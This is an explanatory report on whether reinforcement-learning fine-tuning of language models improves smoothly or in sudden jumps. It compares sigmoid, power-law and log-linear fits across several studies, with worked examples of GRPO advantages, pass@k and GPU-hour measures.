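# Sudden capability jumps and smooth scaling in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

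## What do smooth and sudden gains mean in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models. A model that already writes fluent text attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Averaged over many problems, performance during this stage can climb along a smooth S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. On some narrow families of problems, performance instead stays near zero for hundreds of training steps and then rises abruptly to near perfection.

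RL fine-tuning comes after pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Pre-training gives the network broad knowledge of language and the world, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it weights every token equally, whether or not the token belongs to a good answer. The term "base model" refers to the model at the start of RL fine-tuning, which may already have been trained on worked examples after pre-training.

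From 2018 to 2023, developers made progress mainly by enlarging pre-training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. RL at first used little compute by comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the programming-software company used more compute after pre-training than during it for this later model.

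### One step of training

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, break the training loop into rollout, verification and update. The model writes one or more complete responses to a problem, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters based on the grades. Each complete response, including its reasoning, is one attempt, which many papers call a rollout.

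In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can score a model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts such programs, which run unit tests or check for exact matches, with training on human preferences, where the scorer is a learned model. A score from such a program is called a verifiable reward, and the simplest version is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't verify the reasoning. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that solves 2x + 4 = 10 by nonsensical steps but still reaches x = 3, which would earn the full reward.

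Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it was useful.

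If 2 of the 16 attempts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125. Subtracting the mean gives 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 for each correct attempt and 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.125 × 0.875) or about 0.33, gives advantages of roughly +2.65 and −0.38. The update then shifts the parameters so that the tokens of the two correct attempts become more probable and those of the fourteen failures slightly less so. One success weighs as much as seven failures because there are seven failures for each success. The subtraction matters more than the division here, as Khatri and colleagues saw similar performance without the division.

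If all 16 attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the rewards don't change the parameters. The same happens if all 16 succeed, because the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The original GRPO also has a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which still applies but carries no information about the problem. The model therefore learns nothing about how to solve the task from a group with identical rewards, even though that group takes as much compute as any other.

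How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success, p. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to collect at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. That comes to 3 attempts at p = 50%, about 8 at 12.5%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as poor a source of learning as one it solves 1% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, reports that groups with only correct attempts become more common as training goes on, so it keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. Mixed groups are also scarce on problems that the base model almost never solves, which is one reason RL can stall on them.

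### Measuring performance and compute

The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems. A pass rate of 50% can mean that the model solves half the problems every time or every problem half the time.

A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, pass@128 is about 72%. The model would still fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time, so 128 failures do not show that a problem is out of its reach.

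*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate directly into the pass@k formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. When c of n attempts are correct, the standard estimator instead counts combinations to find the chance that k attempts drawn from the n without replacement include at least one correct one. For the group above, with 2 correct out of 16, this gives a pass@8 of 77%, compared with 66% from the naive formula.

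Pass rate and pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a base model solves every problem 5% of the time, and the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, training has raised the pass rate from 5% to 60% but lowered pass@128 from nearly 100% to 60%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a milder version of this in real models, where the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small and lower when k was large. A steep rise in the pass rate may therefore reflect greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve some of the time.

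Studies often report compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a run on 80 processors uses 16,000 GPU-hours in 200 hours, a little over eight days. The unit is convenient but rough, because a newer chip does more work in an hour than an older one, and idle processors add GPU-hours without training the model. A better-organized system can therefore show a steeper curve of performance against GPU-hours even when the model learns the same amount.

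On a linear compute axis, equal distances represent equal amounts of compute. On a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the step from 50,000 to 100,000. Most plots of performance against compute use a logarithmic axis, which stretches the beginning of training, compresses the end, and makes some runs look slow to start.

### Three shapes of curve

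The best-known curve comes from pre-training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, follows power laws in model size, data and compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general form as a floor plus a term that shrinks with compute C raised to a fixed exponent. Turned upside down for a score that rises, it reads

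R(C) = A − D/C^α

where R is performance, A the ceiling, and D and α positive constants. The remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with every doubling of compute. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the gap falls along a straight line. In language-model pre-training the exponent is often small. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the gap.

A log-linear law is simpler:

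R(C) = a + b log C

Under a log-linear scaling law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a law fitted to pass rates must eventually fail.

The sigmoid curve, in the form that Khatri and colleagues use, is

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Performance starts at R_0 and approaches the ceiling A. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which performance has made half of its total gain, and the steepness B sets how quickly performance rises around that point. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. By October 2026 Xiao and Zhu's textbook presented this S shape as a finding about RL, but it cites Khatri and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

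The table compares three invented curves. The power law and the sigmoid curve both have a ceiling of 60%. With each doubling, the power law closes 30% of the remaining gap to that ceiling, while the log-linear law adds 8 points. The sigmoid curve starts at 20%, with a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2.

| GPU-hours | Power law | Log-linear law | Sigmoid curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
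| 1,000 | 32.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.4% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| 4,000 | 46.3% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| 8,000 | 50.4% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| 16,000 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 59.4% |

The power-law curve gains the most in the first doubling and less in each later one. The sigmoid curve gains about 6 points in the first doubling, then 12, 12, 6 and barely 2. At 2,000 GPU-hours the three curves are within five points of each other, but the next doubling adds 6 points on one curve and 12 on another.

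The choice of axis also affects whether a sigmoid curve appears to start slowly. When compute is on a linear axis, a curve with a steepness of 1 or less has no slow start, because each additional GPU-hour yields less improvement than the one before. If the steepness is above 1, progress per GPU-hour rises before it falls.

### Three things called a jump

Writers on AI progress use "jump" to mean an abrupt gain during one training run, a steep stretch on a curve of performance against compute, or a large gain from one public model to the next.

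Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a clear case of an abrupt gain during a run. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a family of invented programming puzzles for which its pass@128 was zero. The model did not improve when they rewarded only complete solutions, so they began with partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts were fully correct. The figure then rose suddenly and ended near 100%. They call this grokking, a term first used for networks that generalize long after memorizing their training data.

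A steep stretch on a performance-compute curve need not be abrupt in this way. The sigmoid curve in the table gains 24 of its 40 points between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, but that is a quadrupling of compute, and testing the model at intervals would show the score rising a little each time. Such curves also usually show an average over many problems, whereas Sun and colleagues tracked a single family of problems.

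A large gain between two public models doesn't show whether the improvement was smooth or sudden during training, because users see only the released models. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by taking RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. Users got the whole improvement on one day, but Cursor reports that on its internal benchmark, the model passed Composer 1 early in training and kept improving as RL continued. Twenty times the compute is a little over four doublings, so even the smooth log-linear law in the table would produce a gap of about 35 points between two such releases.

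The base model stayed the same in that case, which makes the effect of RL easier to isolate than usual. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 went through continued pre-training on top of an open model, Kimi K2.5, before its own large-scale RL, and that better pre-training improved the results of that RL. Any lead Composer 2 has over Composer 1.5 therefore has several causes, and outsiders cannot determine the effect of RL from the two scores.

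Evidence for one kind of jump is not evidence for another. A puzzle family may go from failure to mastery in a few dozen steps, but if it is one of hundreds in a test set and each improves at a different time, the average can still rise smoothly. The average would rise steeply if every problem improved gradually over the same period, even with no jump on any of them. A large gap between two releases is consistent with sudden gains on individual problems, with gradual gains across all of them, or with RL having contributed little.

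In practice, these cases differ in how much warning they give. Where a power law holds, a forecaster can use a few early doublings to estimate the factor by which the gap shrinks, then extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that such laws describe a limited range and can change slope outside it. Early points on a sigmoid curve are less useful for forecasting. A straight line through the first two sigmoid values in the table would predict 39% at 4,000 GPU-hours, below the true 52%, and a line through the next two would predict 76% at 16,000, above the true 59%.

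A plateau at zero can be even harder to interpret, because a flat line looks the same whether the rise is fifty steps away or never comes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that when the right action was rare in a small artificial puzzle world, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. They could predict which runs would learn it, but they did so by calculating the expected number of early successes before training began, not by looking at the plateau.

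## What shape did the largest public study of RL training curves find?

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, found that the pass rate on held-out problems followed a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. Their data support the upper part of the S well but give little evidence of a slow start. With a stable training recipe, they could predict the second half of a run from the first. They wanted to make RL fine-tuning predictable in the same way as pre-training, where developers compare ideas on small runs and extrapolate the results before they commit to a large one.

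### The experiments

Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. The team first trained it on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning examples, so it could already reason at length when RL began. They also trained Llama-4 Scout 17B×16, a larger mixture-of-experts model. It has 16 sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so only 17 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

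Nearly all the training problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems, and a program checked the final answers. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Each attempt could be up to about 14,000 tokens long, with 12,000 of them for reasoning.

The team set aside 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, again with 16 attempts at each. Each point on their curves is therefore an average over 16,000 attempts, with a sampling error of at most 0.4 percentage points.

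Tests of single design choices took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see what each contributed. The largest runs took 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. All the RL runs used Nvidia's GB200 chips.

### The fitted curve

The formula is the sigmoid curve from the previous section:

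R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate on the held-out problems after C GPU-hours, R_0 the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the midpoint and B the steepness.

For the standard ScaleRL run on the 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. At C = 2,542, the ratio C_mid/C is 1, so the denominator is 2 and the model has made half its gain. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the ratio is 0.318, which becomes 0.111 when raised to the power 1.92, so the model has made 1/1.111, or 90%, of its gain. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives 97%.

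The paper's table of fitted values does not list R_0. With a starting pass rate of 30%, chosen here only for illustration, the three pass rates would be 45.5%, 57.9% and 60.1%.

Fitting a ceiling, midpoint and steepness to one noisy curve is difficult because a slightly higher ceiling with a slightly lower steepness can match the same points. The team therefore tried every ceiling from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, pairing each with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They computed the best steepness for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

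### How well early training predicted later training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of the 16,000-hour runs and compared its extrapolation with the remaining measurements. In the largest run, they fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000, which the run reached after 7,400 training steps. For Scout, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. In each case, the later measurements lay close to the curve.

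These are real forecasts, but they cover a period when little improvement remained. In the standard run, the model had made 90% of its fitted gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, so the second half added only 7% of the gain, or about two percentage points with a starting pass rate of 30%. The largest run had an A of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of 10,909, which puts it at 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. With the same starting pass rate, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added 1.6 points. The tests show that the run kept flattening as the sigmoid curve predicted, but not that anyone could have foreseen the steep middle from the beginning.

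The team ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings to measure how much the fitted ceiling, A, varies by chance. The three estimates were within 0.015 of their middle value, and the team adopted 0.02 as the margin of error. That margin may be too narrow for the study's other recipes, because it is based on only three runs, all of the steadiest recipe.

Later work raises doubts about how often such a ceiling can be measured. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a ceiling only for its 20-million-parameter models, because its larger models had not begun to level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that fitted curves were more reliable for some training mixtures and kinds of test than for others.

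### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

With enough compute, a slower recipe catches up with a faster one if both have the same ceiling, but it may not if their ceilings differ. The team wrote in its slides for the 2026 ICLR conference that training for longer cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe.

Switching the loss function from DAPO to either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO, raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin. The loss function is the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes. The machines that generate attempts usually run a few steps behind the machines that update the model, so a token's probability may have changed by the time the model learns from it. Under DAPO, the model stops learning from a token in a successful attempt once the token's probability has risen past a set limit. CISPO caps the weight of such a token instead, so the model keeps learning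 from it.

Numerical precision mattered for a related reason. The software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model also raised the ceiling, as the fitted values show.

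| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint (C_mid), GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8B model | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Responses up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Scout, 17B×16 | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Scout outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth as much RL compute. Each of the other two changes delayed the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000, so both would have looked like mistakes if judged after a few thousand GPU-hours.

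The next table shows the formula's results using the fitted values for the two batch sizes and a starting pass rate of 30% for both. The figures for the smaller batch beyond 16,000 GPU-hours are extrapolations.

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

The smaller batch leads by 16 points at 4,000 GPU-hours and by 7 at 16,000, and the curves cross near 38,000. A developer who stopped both runs at 16,000 GPU-hours and kept the leader would have kept the recipe with the lower ceiling. However, the two fitted ceilings differ by only 3.5 points, and identical runs of ScaleRL could differ by up to 3.

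Other choices mainly changed how quickly training approached its ceiling. PipelineRL, a way of organizing the machines, sends each new version of the model immediately to the machines that write attempts, even in the middle of an attempt, so less hardware sits idle. It reached a similar ceiling to the usual arrangement with less compute. The study's abstract lists PipelineRL among the choices that leave the ceiling roughly unchanged, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that move it.

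Whether a choice affected the ceiling or the speed also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the fitted ceilings all stayed within the 0.02 margin. Going back to the DAPO loss, which had lowered the ceiling so much in the earlier comparison, now mostly lowered the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. So a fitted ceiling applies to a whole recipe, with its model, data and response length, and is not a general limit on what RL can teach.

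Some recipes did not follow a sigmoid curve long enough for its ceiling to be informative. The team's initial baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after about 6,000. The usual warning sign was a growing share of attempts that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. When that share reached 10–15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL tells the model to finish when its reasoning gets too long, and on the 8-billion-parameter model the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Some GSPO runs collapsed suddenly halfway through, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier copy of the model did not help.

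The DAPO loss was also very sensitive to its clipping limit. Khatri and colleagues got a fitted ceiling of 53% with a limit that let a token's probability rise by 26%, but 48% with a limit of 27%. It is unclear why such a small change would matter so much. Some of the difference may be chance, since nobody measured how much the ceiling varies between identical DAPO runs.

### The comparison with a power law

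The evidence for the sigmoid over the power law comes largely from the 100,000-GPU-hour run. Khatri and colleagues fitted both curves to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. The sigmoid gave 0.645, close to the roughly 0.65 at which the run flattened out. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data alone, such as that from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

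The sigmoid's fitted ceiling of 0.645 lies well inside the range searched, so the search's upper limit of 0.80 did not determine it, although that limit did rule out a ceiling of 1.0.

Fitting one power law to both the slow and fast parts of the run gave an absurdly high ceiling because a power law requires each doubling of compute to close the same share of the remaining gap. On the fitted sigmoid, the doubling from 1,500 to 3,000 GPU-hours closes 7% of the gap to the ceiling, and the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 closes 64%. No power law with a ceiling of 0.645 can match both. A much higher ceiling makes the late progress small relative to the remaining gap, which brings the two shares closer together and improves the fit.

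At high compute the two forms agree. Write x for (C_mid/C)^B, so that the model has made 1/(1 + x) of its gain. When C is far above C_mid, x is small and 1/(1 + x) is nearly 1 − x. Putting this into the sigmoid formula gives

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R_0) · C_mid^B / C^B

which is the power law A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R_0) · C_mid^B and B in the role of the exponent.

In the standard run, at 16,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid gives 97.2% of the gain and this power law gives 97.1%. At 8,000, they give 90.0% and 88.9%. At the midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, the sigmoid gives 50% and the power law gives zero, and at lower compute the power law falls below the starting pass rate. The choice between the two forms therefore depends on the lower half of the curve.

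### The missing beginning

The lower half is also where the study has the least data. For most runs, Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, which is about 1,000 steps or roughly one epoch (one pass through all the training problems). They report that the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, and that the sigmoid pattern came afterwards. They excluded the period because early training is noisy and less stable recipes often stalled or strayed from the curve there. Studies of pre-training do something similar.

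Steady improvement looks like a slow start when GPU-hours are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a model gains 10 points at a constant rate over 1,500 GPU-hours. It gains about 0.7 points between 100 and 200 GPU-hours, and 5 points between 750 and 1,500. Both intervals are doublings, so they have the same width on the plot, and the line curves upward like the start of an S-curve.

The fitted values show a similar pattern. On a linear axis, the curve for the standard ScaleRL run is steepest at about 1,400 GPU-hours, just before the fitted data begin, so throughout those data each additional GPU-hour produced a smaller gain than the one before.

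The largest run's fitted curve keeps speeding up until about 4,900 GPU-hours, but only three tests after the start of training fall within that period, so the run doesn't offer much better evidence. Its larger batches made each step use more compute, and 100 steps took about 1,350 GPU-hours. The fitted ceiling and steepness came out the same with and without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, but this is not very reassuring because leaving those hours out removes hardly any points.

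When the team trained one model on both mathematics and code, the fitted curve for mathematics had a steepness of 2.05 and the one for code had a steepness of 1.09. The code curve stops speeding up after fewer than 100 GPU-hours, so on a linear axis it has almost no slow start.

Other researchers have also found that early gains are fast. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the same kind of curve and left out all data below 100,000 generated attempts, because performance rose much faster in the first few rounds than in the later trend. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary on Khatri and colleagues' work, describes the standard shape of an RL run as "a quick rise then a slow saturation" and says about 80% of the gain often comes in the first few steps. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the part of the curve that the study left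 out.

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a smooth curve on them does not guarantee one on other kinds of problem. In the largest run, performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also improved steadily. But with smaller batches, performance on outside tests stalled early while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Interconnects adds that the study used mostly one data set and gives no guidance on choosing a base model.

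### A smaller study of the first epoch

In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, an ICLR workshop paper, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) of the software company Nutanix studied the part of training that Khatri and colleagues mostly left out. They used GRPO to train four models on mathematics problems for up to one epoch: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion. To save memory, they compressed the models and trained only a small set of added parameters. An earlier version of the study, *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), describes runs on a single A100 graphics processor with eight attempts per problem.

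In all four models, the reward rose slowly during the first 10% of the epoch, sharply between 10% and 20%, and then levelled off. Some 70–80% of the total improvement came before the plateau. Ghosh and colleagues measured progress as a share of training steps, on a linear scale, so the slow start cannot be an effect of a logarithmic axis.

They attribute the phases to changes in how much the model can learn from its attempts, which is little while high rewards are rare and again once the rewards within a group hardly differ. They did not test this explanation separately.

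The study's numbers don't fit its description neatly. It advises stopping after 70–80% of an epoch, although the plateau it describes begins at 20%. The earlier version suggests stopping at 20–30%. It also fitted an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 10% of the epoch, which puts half of the models' improvement before the end of the supposedly slow phase.

The earlier version reports final rewards of 20.8 for the larger Llama model and 8.7 for the smaller one, with 19.8 and 8.4 for the two Qwen models. These are reward points, not pass rates. In the fitted formula, the rise during training accounts for only 0.4 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the starting reward and a term for model size. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether larger models gain more from RL.

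The later version replaced the S-shaped formula with a simpler one:

R(t, M) = R_steady · (1 − exp(−t/M^0.3))

where t is training time, M the size of the model and R_steady the reward at the plateau. According to this formula an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a third longer to level off than a 3-billion-parameter one, since (8/3)^0.3 is 1.34. But the formula rises fastest at the very beginning, so it has no slow phase at all. It looks S-shaped only when plotted against the logarithm of time.

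*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, acknowledges the problem and adds a term for momentum, the tendency of the training algorithm to keep moving the parameters in the direction of earlier updates. Momentum takes time to build, which gives the curve a slow start. The new formula accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models.

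The small and large studies conflict less directly than they seem to. One epoch in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup was about 1,000 steps, so a slow phase lasting a tenth of an epoch would have taken about 100 steps, the gap between two of their tests. They could easily have missed such a phase. They also raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from zero over the first 100 steps, and that alone would have slowed the model's early improvement.

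## Does a sigmoid fit better than a power law or a straight line?

A sigmoid fits better when a run continues until performance levels off. Over shorter ranges, a power law or a straight line against the logarithm of compute often fits about as well. Researchers have reported all three fits for RL fine-tuning, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured and when they stopped training.

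*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law to models of widely different sizes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses straight lines for small chess-playing models, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight lines for a commercial model. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a line to the same runs, then trained for longer to see which still fit. The table compares these studies with the sigmoid fits of Khatri and colleagues.

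| Study | Curve | What it measures | Compute | Test of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Sigmoid | Pass rate on held-out mathematics problems | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Second half of a run from the first |
| Tan and colleagues | Power law | Failure rate on held-out mathematics problems | About 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPs | Late training from early training; largest model from smaller ones |
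| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Straight line | Pass rate on chess puzzles | About 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPs | Runs and model sizes left out of the fit |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sigmoid and straight line | Scores on five public tests | GPU-hours, over 350 training steps | Steps 200 to 350 from the first 200 |
| Meta | Straight line | Pass rate and pass@16 on training problems | Training steps | None reported |

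FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Tan and colleagues count 6 per parameter for each token, which covers the training update. The chess researchers count 10 because they also include writing the attempts and comparing the model with its starting point. On a logarithmic axis, a constant factor like this moves a curve sideways without changing its shape.

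### A power law in the failure rate

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems sorted from easy to hard. They used versions fresh from pre-training and versions that already followed instructions, and repeated each configuration three times. Their measure is the share of failures on 500 held-out problems, which they call the test loss. A pass rate of 40% is a test loss of 0.6. They fitted

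log L = −k(N) log X + E(N)

where L is the test loss, N the number of parameters, and X either the compute or the number of training problems. E(N) sets the height of the straight line on logarithmic axes and k(N) its downward slope, which depends on model size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

For base models, one fit gave a K_max of 0.135 and an N_0 of 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, the slope is 0.047 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.096 for the 32-billion one and 0.114 for the 72-billion one. The slope doubles between 7 and 32 billion parameters but rises by only a fifth between 32 and 72 billion. Each doubling of compute removes about 3% of the remaining failures for the 7-billion model and 8% for the 72-billion one.

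This power law has no ceiling below a 100% pass rate, but that matters little in practice. The 72-billion-parameter model finished with a test loss of about 0.44, and at its fitted slope, reaching 0.10 would take roughly 400,000 times as much compute.

Tan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the early steps of each run and predicting the rest. They also fitted it to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The predictions were close in both tests. However, the paper has no formula for E(N), so a new model's size is enough to predict the slope of its line but not the height.

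R², the share of variation in the data that the curve accounts for, was above 0.99 in every fit. But each R² covers all the model sizes in its fit. Final pass rates ranged from about 6% for the smallest model to about 56% for the largest, and each model has its own E(N), which accounts for that difference. A high overall R² is therefore weak evidence about the shape of any single run.

The same form fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but K_max was lower, between 0.074 and 0.091. The fitted values for one model family therefore don't apply to another.

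In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones always did better for the same compute, though they suspected that this would not continue indefinitely. When they added larger models, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion one, because a smaller model gets more training steps from the same compute.

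In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 30% of training steps in the same data, and it closely matched the rest. Its midpoint was at 3,600 to 5,900 training problems, depending on the model. At 512 problems per step, that is 7 to 11 steps into a run of about 100, so any slow start was very short. On their logarithmic plot, the S-shaped curve is steepest near its midpoint and flatter at both ends, and the power law approximates the steepest part with a constant slope. The experiment doesn't settle which curve is right.

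### Failure rates and pass rates on different axes

Part of the disagreement comes from what is plotted on the vertical axis. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20% and its failure rate falls as a power law of compute with a slope of 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.79, so the pass rate rises from 20% to 36%, 50%, 60% and 68%. On logarithmic axes the failure rate falls in a straight line, while the pass rate gains less with each tenfold increase.

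With a smaller slope, the power law is almost a straight line. At a slope of 0.047, the pass rate rises from 20% to 28.2% after a tenfold increase in compute and to 35.6% after a hundredfold increase. A straight line between the first and last values passes through 27.8% at the tenfold increase, only 0.4 points below the power law. The standard deviation across repeated runs of the 7-billion-parameter model in Tan and colleagues' study was larger than that, at about 1.5 points.

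The reason is that a power with a small exponent is nearly linear in the logarithm. If compute has grown by a factor of c, the failure rate has shrunk by a factor of

c^(−k) ≈ 1 − k ln c

as long as k ln c is small. A power law in failures is then almost the same as a log-linear law in successes.

Plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale also makes gains at low pass rates look small. Going from a 5% to a 10% pass rate doubles a model's successes but lowers its failure rate only from 0.95 to 0.90. Going from 80% to 90% halves the failure rate, which looks about 13 times as large on the plot. A slow start near zero is therefore hard to see on such a plot, even when it is clear in the pass rate.

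### Straight lines from unfinished runs

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess because it allows control over every stage of training. The models were pre-trained on human games, then trained on worked-out lines of play, and finally trained with RL on puzzles. An attempt earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

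They began with the sigmoid curve, but most of their runs ended before performance levelled off. Many different ceilings would have fitted those runs about equally well. They therefore replaced the sigmoid with a tangent, the straight line that touches it at one point and has the same slope there. In the notation of the sigmoid formula, the slope is

b = B ln(10) · (R − R_0)(A − R) / (A − R_0)

where R is the pass rate at the chosen point and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The slope is zero at the starting pass rate and at the ceiling, and greatest halfway between them. Take a sigmoid that rises from 20% to 60% with a steepness of 2. At its midpoint the slope is 46 points per tenfold increase, but at 56%, with nine-tenths of the gain complete, it is only 17.

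The slope of a fitted line therefore depends partly on when the researcher measures it. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger models had low slopes because they were already close to the ceiling. The researchers used harder puzzles for their main analysis and caution that a straight line over the measured range is not evidence of unlimited improvement.

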